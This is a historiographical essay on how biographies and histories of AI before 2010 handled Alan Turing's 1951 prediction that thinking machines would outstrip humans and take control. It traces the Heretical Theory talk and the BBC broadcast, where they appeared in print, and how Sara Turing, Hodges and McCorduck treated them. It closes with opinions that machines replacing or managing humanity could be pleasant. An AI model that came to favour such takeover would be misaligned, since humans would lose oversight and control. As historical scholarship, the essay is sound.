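# How histories of AI before 2010 treated Turing's prediction that machines would take control

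## What Turing said in 1951 and where it could be read

Alan Turing (1912–1954) was an English mathematician. In 1936 he described an abstract version of the modern computer. He broke German naval ciphers during the Second World War, then designed a computer for the National Physical Laboratory in London, and spent his last years at the University of Manchester, which had one of the first working computers. Outside mathematics, most people know him for the imitation game, which he proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), an article in the philosophy journal *Mind* ("the 1950 paper"). In the game, an interrogator in a separate room questions a man and a woman and tries to tell from their typed answers which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He offered this as a replacement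 for the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. Later writers renamed the game the Turing test.

In 1951 Turing gave two talks in which he said that thinking machines might surpass people. In one of them he also said that we should expect the machines to take control. Some histories of artificial intelligence and biographies of Turing published up to 2010 print these closing remarks (the takeover passages), some make light of them, and some describe the imitation game but leave the remarks out. To judge any of these books fairly, we need to know what Turing said and how much of it was in print when the book was written.

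### The Heretical Theory talk

King's College, Cambridge, which holds Turing's papers, catalogues *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory* (c. 1951) as a lecture to the '51 Society at Manchester. But the philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited the collection *The Essential Turing* (2004), describes The '51 Society as a discussion programme that the BBC Home Service made in its Manchester studio, with a guest's talk followed by a panel discussion. He cites a 2001 interview with the mathematician Peter Hilton, a regular on the panel. In 1999 Copeland had called the talk a "lecture" to distinguish it from Turing's radio broadcasts. Nobody seems to have established the exact date.

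Most of the talk is about teaching a machine. Turing questions the common claim that "You cannot make a machine to think for you" and sketches a machine that could learn. It would keep a record of everything it had heard, said and played, indexed so that it could look up how similar situations had turned out. A schoolmaster would train it with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. Turing discusses the consequences of such machines only briefly, in the last paragraph.

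Turing begins by assuming, "for the sake of argument", that such machines are a genuine possibility. He says that building them would meet great opposition unless religious toleration has advanced a long way since Galileo's time, and that intellectuals would also object, out of fear for their jobs. He thinks the intellectuals would probably be mistaken, because they would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were trying to say (a handwritten addition to the typescript) and in keeping their own intelligence up to the machines' standard.

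Turing's explanation of why it would be difficult to keep up with the machines makes this more than a joke at his colleagues' expense. Once machine thinking had started, he says, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they would be able to "converse with each other to sharpen their wits". He therefore concludes that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", in the way that Samuel Butler mentions in *Erewhon*.

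Turing uses "therefore" to present machine control as a conclusion from the premises that machines would improve quickly, would not lose what they had learned by dying, and would learn from one another. The argument depends on his opening supposition, which he does not claim to have proved. Given that supposition, his wording is firm, since "should have to expect" is much stronger than "might". He does not explain how cleverer machines would come to hold power over people, and only refers to Butler.

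Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) is a satirical novel about a country whose people have destroyed their machines. A treatise within the novel, *The Book of the Machines*, persuaded them to do it. In it, an Erewhonian scholar argues that consciousness once arose on a lifeless planet and may arise again in machines, which are developing faster than any plant or animal ever did. The scholar fears the speed of this change, not any existing machine, and wants people to stop it "while we can still check it". A later chapter adds that machines can slowly turn from servants into masters as people become unable to do without them. Turing does not say which part he had in mind, but if it was this one, he was thinking of growing dependence rather than a revolt.

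### The May 1951 broadcast

"Can Digital Computers Think?" aired on the BBC's Third Programme, a radio service for serious music, literature and talks, on 15 May 1951 and again on 3 July. It was part of a series in which five British computing pioneers explained their work. A single Third Programme broadcast drew an estimated 90,000 listeners in 1949, and audiences seem not to have grown much in the next few years (Jones, 2004, *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*).

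Turing's main argument in the broadcast is that a digital computer could imitate a brain if the brain is a machine whose behaviour could in principle be calculated. He reasons that a digital computer can imitate any other calculating machine, provided it has enough storage, enough speed and the right programme. He admits that nobody knows how to write the programme, but says he is inclined to think that somebody will find it. He also repeats his forecast for the end of the century in a looser form, saying that it would be extremely difficult to guess whether typed answers came from a man or a machine.

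After dealing with what he calls the rational arguments, Turing turns to the "irrational" ones, the objections of people who simply dislike the idea of a thinking machine. The takeover passage begins here. Turing says a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do", and he asks what would become of us then. He says that "even if we could" hold the machines down, perhaps by cutting their power "at strategic moments", people would still feel "greatly humbled" as a species.

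Turing then compares the danger from machines with the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede us. He says hardly anyone would dispute that this could happen in theory, but we have lived with these animals for so long without their getting much cleverer that we no longer worry about it. We feel that it will not happen for several million years, if at all. The danger from machines, he says, "is much closer". If it comes at all, it will almost certainly come within the next millennium, which makes it "remote but not astronomically remote" and "certainly something which can give us anxiety". Turing observes that speakers on this subject usually offer the audience a grain of comfort by naming some human characteristic that no machine could ever imitate. He declines to do so, "for I believe that no such bounds can be set." He ends by saying that trying to build a thinking machine should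 help us find out how we think.

Turing's statement in the broadcast is weaker than the one in the Heretical Theory talk, and a historian who had only the broadcast would be right to report it as weaker. He does not say that machines will take control, only that they may come to think better than we do and that this is a real danger. His words "even if we could" leave open whether the off switch would work. The passage is also easy to misreport, because he introduces the worry as an example of irrational opposition, but then never refutes it and comes close to sharing it. A reader who stops at the introduction will think Turing is dismissing the fear.

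Turing's phrase "within the next millennium" sets an outer limit on when the danger might arrive, far later than the year 2000, his forecast for typed answers. In the Heretical Theory talk he gives no date. He says the interval would be short once machine thinking had begun, which is compatible with a long wait beforehand.

Martin Armstrong reviewed the talk in *The Listener*, a BBC weekly, on 24 May 1951, nine days after the broadcast. Jones could find no other review. Armstrong recalled the question of where we would be if machines could think, and replied that he disliked the idea because it misused the word "think", not because it frightened him.

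### Related remarks in the better-known texts

Turing had already discussed machines as intellectual rivals in "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, though he did not say there that they would take control. The report opens with the reasons why people assume that machines cannot be intelligent. The first is their unwillingness to admit that mankind might have "any rivals in intellectual power". Turing says intellectuals feel this as much as anyone, since they have more to lose. Those who do admit the possibility, he says, agree that it would be "very disagreeable". He compares it with the prospect of another animal species superseding us, which is surely the source of the pigs and rats he mentioned in 1951. He replies that the objection is purely emotional and does not really need refuting, but he concedes that people who are swayed by it will be left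 "rather uneasy about the whole project".

The 1950 paper has a version of the same exchange. Among nine opinions opposed to his own, Turing includes the "Heads in the Sand" objection, which says that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope that they cannot do it. He says the objection arises because we like to believe that Man is superior to the rest of creation. We would most like Man to be shown to be necessarily superior, because then there would be "no danger of him losing his commanding position". Turing thinks the argument is too slight to need refuting. He says consolation would be more appropriate and suggests that people might look for it in the transmigration of souls.

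That is the closest the paper comes to the takeover passages, and it is quite close. Machines acquire this "commanding position" at the end of the Heretical Theory talk. In 1950, Turing describes other people's dread of losing it but does not say whether he expects the loss. He closes the paper with a hope that machines "will eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", then asks whether to start them on chess or on English, without considering what would happen if the machines won.

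The paper also contains some of the ingredients of the 1951 argument. Turing says that a machine may alter its own programmes after observing the results of its behaviour, and he puts this in "the near future". He says that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant" of what is going on inside it. He does not connect these remarks or draw any conclusion from them about who would end up in charge.

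Butler also appears in Turing's paper in *Mind*, but only in the bibliography. The first entry is *Erewhon*, with the three chapters on the machines listed by number. Turing misdates the novel to 1865. Butler says in a preface that he rewrote and enlarged an earlier article, "Darwin among the Machines", that year, so Turing may have confused the article with the novel. A reader of *Mind* could have followed the reference and found a warning about machines, but could not have learned from the paper what Turing thought of it.

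A historian who read only the 1950 paper would therefore have found a fearful objection to thinking machines, Turing's dry reply and his hope that machines would compete with people, but not his prediction that they would take control. The paper was also by far the easiest of the texts to find. *Alan Turing's Scientific Papers*, Andrew Hodges's online guide to where each piece appeared, lists reprints in the anthology *The World of Mathematics* (1956), in part in *The Mind's I* (1981), and in *The Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (1990). The 1948 report was not printed until 1968, in a collection of papers on cybernetics, and was reprinted in 1969 in the series *Machine Intelligence*.

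### Where the two talks could be read

The record for the takeover passages themselves is shorter.

- 1951: The BBC broadcasts "Can Digital Computers Think?" in May and repeats it in July. No sound recording survives. The BBC's archive has a transcript, and King's College, Cambridge, has Turing's script.
- 1959: Sara Turing, his mother, prints the Heretical Theory talk in her biography *Alan M. Turing* (Heffer, Cambridge), pages 128–134. Copeland says that her text contains some errors, without listing them. She also describes the May 1951 broadcast, in a chapter with the title *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery*.
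- 1992: North-Holland publishes *Mechanical Intelligence*, the volume of Turing's *Collected Works* that covers computers and machine intelligence, with Darrel Ince as editor. It has the 1948 report and the 1950 paper, but neither of the 1951 talks.
- 1996: The journal *Philosophia Mathematica* prints the Heretical Theory talk.
- 1999: Copeland publishes both talks in *Machine Intelligence 15* (Oxford University Press), along with a BBC discussion of 1952 in which Turing took part.
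- 2004: Both talks appear in *The Essential Turing* (Oxford University Press). The takeover passages are on page 475, for the Heretical Theory talk, and pages 485–486, for the May 1951 broadcast.
- By 2004: Turing's script for the broadcast is on the web, in the online archive of his papers at King's College. The same archive has typescripts of the Heretical Theory talk, including a further copy of *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory* that the catalogues of 1977 and 1985 had missed.

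Jones notes only that the 1992 volume, *Mechanical Intelligence*, leaves out Turing's radio broadcasts, but Hodges lists the Heretical Theory talk as absent from the *Collected Works* too. *Mechanical Intelligence* was the obvious place to look, and a reader in the mid-1990s who took it for all of Turing's work on thinking machines would have found nothing in it about machines taking control.

Historians should not be held equally responsible for knowing both talks, because one was easier to find in print. The sentence about taking control was published in 1959, in a memoir of Turing by his mother. Not everyone would look there for a paper on machine intelligence, and the text was faulty. But Copeland gives no sign that the errors affected the last paragraph, and a good library would have had the book. Hodges lists no printing of the May 1951 broadcast before 1999. Until then, anyone who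 wanted to read about the off switch and the "not astronomically remote" danger in Turing's own words had to visit an archive or rely on someone who had.

If a history from the 1970s or 1980s does not mention the broadcast, that is very little evidence of its author's judgement. If the same book also omits the Heretical Theory talk, that is better evidence, though it does not prove that the author had read the talk and decided to leave it out. From 2004 access was mostly no longer a problem, since both talks were in one paperback, within fifty pages of the imitation game.

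### Quotation, softening and omission

A history that discusses Turing on machine intelligence can do one of three things with the takeover passages.

- Quotation: the author prints a takeover passage, or paraphrases it closely, and attributes it to Turing. Example: "In a talk of about 1951 Turing said that we should expect machines to take control."
- Softening: the author mentions the passage but presents it as a joke, a cliché or a minor aside, or drops its strongest part. Example: "Turing teased his listeners that they might need to pull the plug."
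- Omission: the author discusses Turing on machine intelligence and does not mention the takeover passages. Example: a chapter that explains the imitation game, answers the objections to it and goes on to the next pioneer.

Quotation and softening can occur in the same book. Copeland prints both talks in full and, in an introduction, calls Turing's vision of the future "now hackneyed". Omission is the hardest of the three to establish, because a passing mention can be in a footnote or under an unexpected index entry, and editions may differ. Establishing it requires searching the text or index of a particular edition, rather than relying on memory. The term does not apply to books about Turing that never raise the question of thinking machines, such as some histories of wartime codebreaking.

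## Turing's biographers: Sara Turing and Andrew Hodges

Turing's mother, Sara Turing, was the first person to put his prediction into print. She was in her seventies and in mourning when she wrote her biography of him, *Alan M. Turing* (1959), and she knew almost nothing about his war work. In the preface, she says her aim was to trace the development of an original mathematician and to record details for "a future biographer" to choose from. The first part of the book is mostly about his life, and the second has more technical detail, which she warned "might prove wearisome to the general reader".

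### What Sara Turing wrote and what she printed

Sara Turing's chapter on her son's radio work, *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery*, fills two pages of the 2012 edition (100–101). She gives the date and title of his May 1951 broadcast, "Can Digital Computers Think?", but does not describe its argument. She heard the talk at his house, but he "stoutly refused" to listen with her and only plucked up the courage when the BBC repeated it in July. As far as she knew, people agreed that he had put his case very clearly. She also approved of the length of the talks in the series, since they did not stop just as they were getting interesting.

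She says more about his views in her account of the BBC discussion of January 1952. Turing discussed whether automatic calculating machines could be said to think with Max Newman, the Manchester mathematician who had once taught him, the Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. His mother writes that Turing "vigorously maintained" that they could, with mild support from Newman, and bore the brunt of the objections, particularly Jefferson's. Her non-expert friends found the discussion very amusing and, on the whole, easy enough to follow.

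In describing these broadcasts, Sara Turing credits her son with the claim that machines can think. She does not mention his warning that they might think better than we do, or his remarks about the off switch and about pigs and rats. She may not have had the script. She calls his talk the second in the series and names three other speakers, but Jones lists five speakers, with Turing third. She omits Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge physicist, who opened the series by telling listeners not to jump to the conclusion that a computer was thinking for itself.

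Sara Turing printed the whole of the Heretical Theory talk, including the sentence about machines taking control, so her book did not simply omit the prediction. Judging by its page numbers in the first edition (128–134), the talk is almost certainly in the technical second part. That part begins with a chapter called *Computing Machinery*, which opens with a long extract from the mathematician John von Neumann on the abstract computer that Turing described in 1936. This is a strange place for the talk, because Turing wrote it for a general audience and included no mathematics. A reader who trusted the preface could have stopped at the end of Turing's life story, before reaching the talk.

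Sara Turing quotes the prediction together with the reasoning that leads up to it. She did not necessarily think it important, since she was assembling material for somebody else to interpret. Thomas Drucker, who reviewed the 2012 edition for the Mathematical Association of America, observes that she could admire her son's work on computers but could not comment on anything technical. He thinks the value of the two technical chapters comes largely from the text that other people supplied, including her son. Her lack of expertise was useful for this history, because a more confident author might have summarised the talk, and a summary could easily have left out the last paragraph.

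Sara Turing told Lyn Newman, Max Newman's wife, that her book had sold scarcely 300 copies, according to *Six autograph letters signed* (2015), a Bonhams auction catalogue entry for some of her letters. The figure is her own, not the publisher's, and it counts copies sold rather than printed. Some copies must have gone to libraries, where each could have had many readers, but the number is still tiny compared with the Third Programme's audience. For more than 35 years, anyone who wanted to read the blunter of Turing's two warnings in print had to find one of those few hundred copies.

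Sara Turing's letters suggest how little known her son was at the time. In 1964 she reported that Sherborne, his old school, was going to name its new science block after him. She had written a short statement of his achievements for the governors because, with one exception, "they knew nothing about him".

Sara Turing did not expect scholars to depend on her book for long. In the preface she refers readers to a collected edition of her son's writings, which North-Holland was going to publish. In 1966 she complained that his friend Robin Gandy, a logician, seemed to be making little progress with it. The volume on machine intelligence appeared in 1992, 33 years after her preface. It contained neither of the 1951 talks, and in this respect was less complete than her memoir.

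The forewords to Sara Turing's book do not mention the prediction either. Lyn Newman wrote the original one under her maiden name, Lyn Irvine. She recommends the book to anyone interested in the nature of genius, and writes about Turing's clothes, silences, running and love of *War and Peace*, but not about thinking machines. The logician Martin Davis does discuss them in his foreword to the 2012 edition, in a section headed "Can Machines Think?" He describes the imitation game, mentions that Turing "even spoke about it on the radio", and judges his forecast for the end of the century far too optimistic. He leaves out the takeover passages, although one of them is in the book. His foreword is too late to count among the histories before 2010, but it shows that a well-informed writer could have the text to hand and still not mention the prediction.

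### Hodges's biography of 1983

The future biographer turned out to be Andrew Hodges, a mathematician, who published *Alan Turing: The Enigma* in 1983. Most later writers have got their picture of Turing from him. In his notes on the book, Hodges reprints a *Times Literary Supplement* review in which Michael Saler gives it most of the credit for rehabilitating Turing after more than 25 years of embarrassed silence. The book has had many paperback editions, with new prefaces in 1992 and 2012, but Hodges has not changed the main text or notes. His treatment of the takeover passages is therefore the same in every edition, though the page numbers may differ in the one the publishers reset in 2014.

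The difficulty of finding the talks might excuse other writers in the early 1980s, but it does not excuse Hodges. He went through the surviving papers, interviewed people who had known Turing, and discussed the May 1951 broadcast when it was still unpublished. He also knew Sara Turing's memoir well, and Drucker says that much of its detail about Turing's life went into Hodges's biography. The memoir contains the Heretical Theory talk, so Hodges had the talk in one of his sources.

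Hodges discusses the broadcast on pages 441–442 of the 1992 edition. He later wrote in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Alan Turing*, that Turing was going over the groundwork of the 1950 paper again, with some new doubts. That describes most of the talk reasonably well, but not the end. In 1948 and 1950 Turing had only discussed other people's fear of being overtaken, and had thought it hardly needed refuting. In the broadcast he warned of the danger himself. A reader looking for changes in Turing's view of thinking will find little new, and can easily miss this change in his tone about the consequences.

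Hodges later explained that his biography discussed the 1950 paper in the light of what seemed to him to be Turing's own doubts about artificial intelligence, which centred on where to draw the line between thinking and living. That question leads away from the takeover passages. A biographer who asks whether a machine without a body or a life could really think will look for the places where Turing hesitates, but at the end of both 1951 talks Turing supposes that machines can think and asks what would happen to us.

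In an early review of Hodges's biography for the London Review of Books, the philosopher Stuart Hampshire counts the 1950 paper as Turing's fourth important achievement and "the first milestone on a now crowded highway of speculation about minds and machines". He spends two paragraphs on its argument, then says that Turing "turned aside to problems in biology" and reports his death in the next sentence. Hampshire mentions neither of the 1951 talks and says nothing about machines surpassing people. Reviewers leave out most of any book, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the prediction was not prominent in the biography.

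The evidence shows that Hodges knew the May 1951 broadcast, dealt with it within two pages, and later described it as largely a return to the 1950 paper. It does not show that his 1983 biography omitted the prediction. The first British edition has 587 pages and could quote the Heretical Theory talk in another chapter. Only a search of the whole text and notes could establish an omission, and the question should stay open until someone reports such a search. The same goes for David Leavitt's *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (2006), a much shorter life of Turing that Davis also recommends.

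### The Shelley and Frankenstein comparisons

Hodges also makes two literary comparisons that affect how a reader would take the prediction, one with the radical poet Percy Shelley and the other with the scientist in *Frankenstein*, the novel by Shelley's wife Mary.

In December 1954, six months after Turing's death, Jefferson wrote to Sara Turing that her son had been childlike, unconventional and unworldly, "a sort of scientific Shelley". She printed part of the letter in her memoir. Jefferson was an odd authority on Turing, having been his chief public opponent on thinking machines since 1949, when he attacked the idea in a lecture called *The Mind of Mechanical Man*. Turing called him an "old bumbler" who never grasped the idea of the mind as a machine.

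Hodges nevertheless thought the description apt. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023), a study of Turing's humour, quotes his discussion of it (p. 439 in the 1983 edition). Hodges starts with the obvious similarities. Turing and Shelley both lived in a mess and had voices that people found hard to bear. But Shelley "stormed out" of respectable society, Hodges writes, while Turing stayed and kept pushing his way through middle-class Britain. A "grin-and-bear-it" English humour and the conventions of the scientific institutions where he worked muted whatever was like Shelley in him.

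The comparison with a muted Shelley may well be right about Turing's manners, but it is misleading about his opinions on machines, which he did not mute. As Gonçalves points out, he stated his strong views on the BBC. A reader who has just learned that Turing hid his radicalism behind English humour will probably take his remark about switching off the machines at strategic moments as another joke. If the 1983 and 1992 editions have the same page numbers, which is likely because the text is unchanged, Hodges makes the comparison only two or three pages before he gets to the broadcast. This is not softening in the strict sense, since Hodges is writing about Turing's character in general and not about a takeover passage, but it could have a similar effect.

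Hodges thought Turing had some social ideas. On page 308 he credits Turing with a "primitive liberalism" and a habit of championing the underdog, and says that these had the flavour of "more Utopian thinkers than Mill". He reports that Turing reminded one person of Tolstoy and that Claude Shannon, the American founder of information theory, compared him with Nietzsche. Hodges himself prefers to compare him with Edward Carpenter, a Victorian socialist who cared about "science, sex and simplicity" more than about organisation. On page 72 he says that the resolve to question authority mattered more to Turing than any political commitment. These passages concern how Turing thought people should live. Hodges does not connect Turing's distrust of authority with the Heretical Theory talk, where Turing tells the intellectuals that machines will outstrip them and then take control of everyone.

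Hodges's comparison with Frankenstein comes closer to Turing's prediction. In Mary Shelley's novel, Victor Frankenstein makes a living creature, abandons it in horror and cannot stop what it does afterwards. Hodges makes the comparison on page 521 and writes of "the proud irresponsibility of pure science". A reader could fairly infer that there was something dangerous about what Turing wanted to build.

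Hodges judged Turing irresponsible, but that judgement is no substitute for Turing's own prediction about what machines would do. A reader who knew only the judgement would naturally suppose that Turing had not thought about the consequences of his work, or had not cared about them. In fact he had thought about them and had described them on the radio, where he declined to offer the usual grain of comfort. Hodges's treatment makes it seem that the biographer was the one worried about the machines, and that Turing was himself a cause for worry.

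Turing's remarks about machines taking control do not clear him of the charge of irresponsibility, and they could even make it worse. He warned his listeners of the danger, then a few sentences later recommended trying to build a thinking machine. Someone who sees a danger and carries on is arguably more to blame than someone who never saw it. In his defence, Turing thought the danger remote, and he chose to raise it in public. Readers need to know what he said to judge between these views, so a biographer who wants to call him irresponsible has a particular reason to quote the takeover passages.

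The comparison with Frankenstein also suggests a different kind of danger. Frankenstein loses control of the one creature he makes through his own failings, but in the Heretical Theory talk the machines can end up in control without anyone failing.

### What Hodges wrote later for general readers

Hodges has kept writing about Turing in shorter pieces, which are easier to judge because they can be checked in full. *My publications on Alan Turing*, a list on his website, includes several from before 2010, among them an essay on the military use of Turing (2003) and one on the Turing test (2008). Three of his general accounts show how he treated the 1951 talks.

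The earliest of the three, Hodges's *Alan Turing* (1995), is a life of Turing based on an entry that Hodges wrote for a biographical dictionary. He calls the 1950 paper the "most lucid and far-reaching expression" of Turing's philosophy of machine and mind, and "essentially the end of his investigation". He gives the radio talks half a sentence, as support for the paper, and says that neither the paper nor the talks seem to have influenced the Americans who founded artificial intelligence later in the 1950s. He does write of a machine "taking over" its own programming work, in describing a 1947 talk, but he clearly omits the prediction that machines would take control. The omission follows from his view of the 1950 paper, since if Turing had finished with the subject in 1950, there was no reason to look for anything new in 1951.

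Hodges mentions both of the 1951 talks on his website, in a page of the Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook called *The Turing Test, 1950*. The page is undated, but he refers in it to events of 2008, so at least part of it is from that year or later. He says the talks have "further points of interest" and tells readers that they can see the scripts in the online archive, but he does not say that one of the talks ends with machines taking control.

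On the same page Hodges discusses the idea that machines will surpass people, which he attributes to others. He begins with Turing's question in the 1950 paper about whether a machine's mind could be like an atomic pile above its critical size, so that one idea put into it would set off many more. Hodges takes this to mean that machine intelligence might take off once it reached a critical mass. He writes that the "logical consequence" is that machines would surpass human abilities as well as match them, and that transhumanists (people who want to use technology to go beyond human limits) treat this as a completely serious starting point. He quotes the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American organisation concerned with the opportunity and risk of powerful AI. He also says that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in an article on how soon superintelligence might arrive, makes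 essentially the same argument as the 1950 paper.

This credits Turing with the premises and other people with the conclusion, though Turing had drawn it himself in the Heretical Theory talk, which Hodges lists on the same page. The page still omits the prediction but, unusually, includes a link that a curious reader could follow to find it. Hodges also traced the later debate about superintelligence to Turing's 1950 paper, which is good evidence that he didn't omit the prediction simply because he saw no connection between Turing and that debate.

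Hodges examines the May 1951 broadcast most closely in his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The current text refers to the 2012 centenary of Turing's birth, so it is not reliable evidence of what Hodges wrote before 2010. He devotes most of a long section to the 1950 paper, and in a later section he identifies two differences between the paper and the broadcast. The first is that Turing was less certain in the broadcast about how to answer the argument from Gödel's theorem, the 1931 result that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Some people have concluded from the theorem that human mathematicians can see truths that no machine could reach.

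The other difference concerns physics. Turing's case for thinking machines required the brain's behaviour to be calculable in principle. In the broadcast he admitted that the astronomer Arthur Eddington had said quantum indeterminacy made such a calculation impossible even in theory. Hodges thinks this one sentence in the broadcast marks the start of a new line of research for Turing. He praises Copeland for drawing attention to it but disagrees with him at some length about what it means.

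Even on Hodges's reading, the broadcast was more than repetition. He had studied it closely enough to build an argument on one sentence, so he is very unlikely to have overlooked Turing's remarks that humans would feel "greatly humbled" as a species and that the danger was "not astronomically remote". He was looking for signs that Turing doubted whether the brain was a computable machine, and the takeover passage contains no such doubt. Just after it, Turing says he believes no bounds can be set to what a machine could imitate.

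Near the end of the entry, Hodges regrets that Turing did not write more about his "ethical philosophy and world outlook". He is thinking mainly of Turing's private life, trial and war work, about which Turing left very little. But in two talks in 1951 Turing said what he thought might become of the human race, and Hodges does not count either talk as part of that world outlook.

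## Pamela McCorduck's Machines Who Think

Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979) came out four years before Hodges's biography of Turing, when Sara Turing's memoir was still the only book-length life of him. McCorduck, an American writer, based her history of artificial intelligence for general readers on interviews with the field's founders. The book stayed in print for nearly twenty years and appeared in many languages, according to a 2016 notice by dusan on the website Monoskop. On her web page for the 2004 edition, McCorduck quotes a reviewer in *AI Magazine* who wrote that she had managed to "forge the template for most subsequent histories", which took both their time line and their larger story from her.

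McCorduck treats Turing as part of the prehistory of AI. She discusses him in the first part of the book, "Beginnings", and puts the turning point at the Dartmouth conference of 1956, a summer meeting in New Hampshire that she describes as "a rite of tribal identification". Turing had died two years earlier. A historian who tells the story in this order needs him to show that somebody was already asking whether machines could think, but does not need his views on what would happen if they did.

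The interviews were also unlikely to bring up Turing's prediction. McCorduck recorded them in the mid-1970s, when most of the founders were, she says, "in robust middle age", and she valued their accounts of what they thought they were doing because these were spontaneous and provisional. She could not interview Turing, who had died in 1954. If Hodges is right that the radio talks had no influence on the American founders, they probably could not have told her about the talks. At least one of them, Cliff Shaw, had little interest in the subject. Shaw had written the Logic Theorist, an early theorem-proving program, with Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. He told McCorduck in June 1975 that he had never seen artificial intelligence as "the threat continually written about in science fiction". He saw it as a way past the limits of operations research, the mathematical study of how organisations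 should make decisions.

### Turing and von Neumann in chapter 3

McCorduck discusses Turing mainly in chapter 3, "The Machinery of Wisdom" (pages 48–69 of the first edition). In her summary on the contents pages, she promises "close attention" to Turing, whom she calls a brilliant British logician who helped design one of the first computers and did much of the early work in artificial intelligence. She contrasts him with the American computer pioneer John von Neumann, who in her account held the opposite view, that computers would never be able to "think".

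McCorduck's contrast between Turing and von Neumann is probably too simple. In his last years von Neumann took a close interest in computers that would help people make decisions, and his doubts were mainly about building a copy of the human mind. But whether or not she is fair to him, the dispute she chose is about whether machines can think. Turing assumes they can in the passages where he predicts that machines will take control, so a writer could fully describe his disagreement with von Neumann without discussing those passages.

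The 1950 paper is the only one of Turing's own texts that McCorduck is known to have used. In his 1986 article *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, the theologian Michael LaChat cites her book as his authority for the Turing test. She had known the paper for nearly twenty years when her book was published. In her memoir, *This Could Be Important* (2019), she recalls searching small science and engineering libraries at Berkeley for early papers on thinking machines, which two professors wanted for an anthology, *Computers and Thought* (1963). One of the papers was Turing's "brilliant and amusing essay" from *Mind*, so she first encountered him as the author of the imitation game.

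In the 1970s McCorduck could also have read the 1948 report. The May 1951 broadcast was still unpublished, so whether she had seen Turing's prediction depends on whether she used Sara Turing's memoir, which had printed the Heretical Theory talk. It would be rather surprising if she hadn't used it, because anyone writing twenty pages about Turing and von Neumann before 1983 had few other sources on Turing's life.

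That is only a guess about her sources, and the contents pages cannot confirm it or show whether she quotes, softens or omits a takeover passage. The verdict on *Machines Who Think* has to stay open until someone checks the chapter, the bibliography and the index. The first two would be quick to check, because the chapter has 22 pages and the bibliography six (359–364 in the first edition). If the bibliography lists Sara Turing's memoir but the text never mentions the prediction, the omission would be one of the more telling ones of the period, because McCorduck would have had access to the talk. It would mean much less if the memoir is not listed.

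Both editions of *Machines Who Think* are worth checking. The 2004 edition has the same fourteen chapter titles as the original, but it runs to 565 pages, up from about 375. McCorduck added a foreword, an afterword and two time lines. Copeland had published both of Turing's talks in 1999, five years before this edition.

### Machines surpassing people in the later chapters

McCorduck considered the possibility that machines might displace humans. In an answer on her web page, she says that she explores the dangerous scenarios further in the book. She does not say in which chapter, but readers can use her summaries to guess where to look.

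The most likely place for McCorduck to discuss Turing's prediction is chapter 13, "Can a Made-Up Mind Be Moral?" (pages 305–328), where she asks whether artificial intelligence can be created and, if so, whether it should be. The critic she names in the summary is Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was dismayed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that we ought not to give computers some jobs, however well they might do them. McCorduck reviews his book and the replies to it.

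Turing expected machines to take control because they would outstrip us. Weizenbaum feared instead that people would hand over decisions requiring human judgement to machines that lacked it, and that institutions would come to rely on computers too heavily to remove them. This is closer to the slow dependence that Butler describes in *Erewhon*, and it could happen even with quite stupid machines. A chapter about Weizenbaum can therefore discuss the ethics of artificial intelligence seriously without addressing Turing's argument.

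The title of chapter 14, "Forging the Gods" (pages 329–358), sounds closer to Turing's prediction, but McCorduck's summary of the chapter is mostly about science. She assesses the claim that artificial intelligence shows how a physical system can embody symbols, and that this could do for the study of the mind what evolutionary theory did for biology. She also treats the field as a bridge between science and art, and ends by speculating about its future. If she discusses machines surpassing humans, it may well be in that speculation.

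McCorduck's summaries of some earlier chapters show more clearly how she regarded people's fear of thinking machines. In chapter 8, "Us and Them", she speculates about why artificial intelligence "seems to provoke people to extremes". In chapter 10 she introduces Shakey, a robot built at the Stanford Research Institute, and says that it rolled into "the hearts and fears of millions" thanks to "some scurrilous publicity". In both places she explains the fear without assessing whether it is justified, much as Turing had done until 1951.

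In *If a machine learns to think, what will it have in mind?* (1984), a reviewer for Christianity Today thought McCorduck not nearly anxious enough. The reviewer compared her unfavourably with Weizenbaum, whom the reviewer credited with at least raising some crucial questions. McCorduck was "deliriously happy" with the idea that man as we have defined him is obsolete, the reviewer wrote, and was "head cheerleader" for the general public. This hostile description fits badly with page 135 of the first edition, where she writes that a thinking machine would amplify our most valued qualities, as other machines have amplified the powers of the body. A machine that amplifies human reason does not obviously make humans obsolete. Still, the reviewer's complaint was that she welcomed the prospect of machines superseding us, not that she had failed to notice it.

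The 2004 afterword, "The Following Quarter-Century of Artificial Intelligence", is about 30,000 words long. In the excerpts on her web page, McCorduck recalls how artificial intelligence moved from the fringes in the late 1970s and early 1980s to become a "celebrity science" that appeared in the gossip columns and set off a commercial frenzy. She had no particular reason to return to Turing in an account of the years after 1979, so if the afterword omits his prediction, the omission would have little significance.

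### Her answers on risk

McCorduck's views on takeover are clearest in the questions and answers she wrote for her web page around the time of the second edition. She says that most people in artificial intelligence regard what their programs do as a form of thinking, and asks why anybody would want machines with merely human intelligence when there are already plenty of humans. "AI's big project", she writes, "is to make intelligences that exceed our own."

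McCorduck gives three opinions on whether our machines will then replace us, and attributes each to "some people". The first is that a smart machine will eventually occupy our ecological niche: "So long, human race." The second is that machines will make us smarter, as the chess champion Garry Kasparov said computers had done for his game. The third is that machines cleverer than we are will not want our niche, and will "lift the burden of managing the planet off our shoulders" while we get on with what we do best. McCorduck calls this "a rather pleasant prospect".

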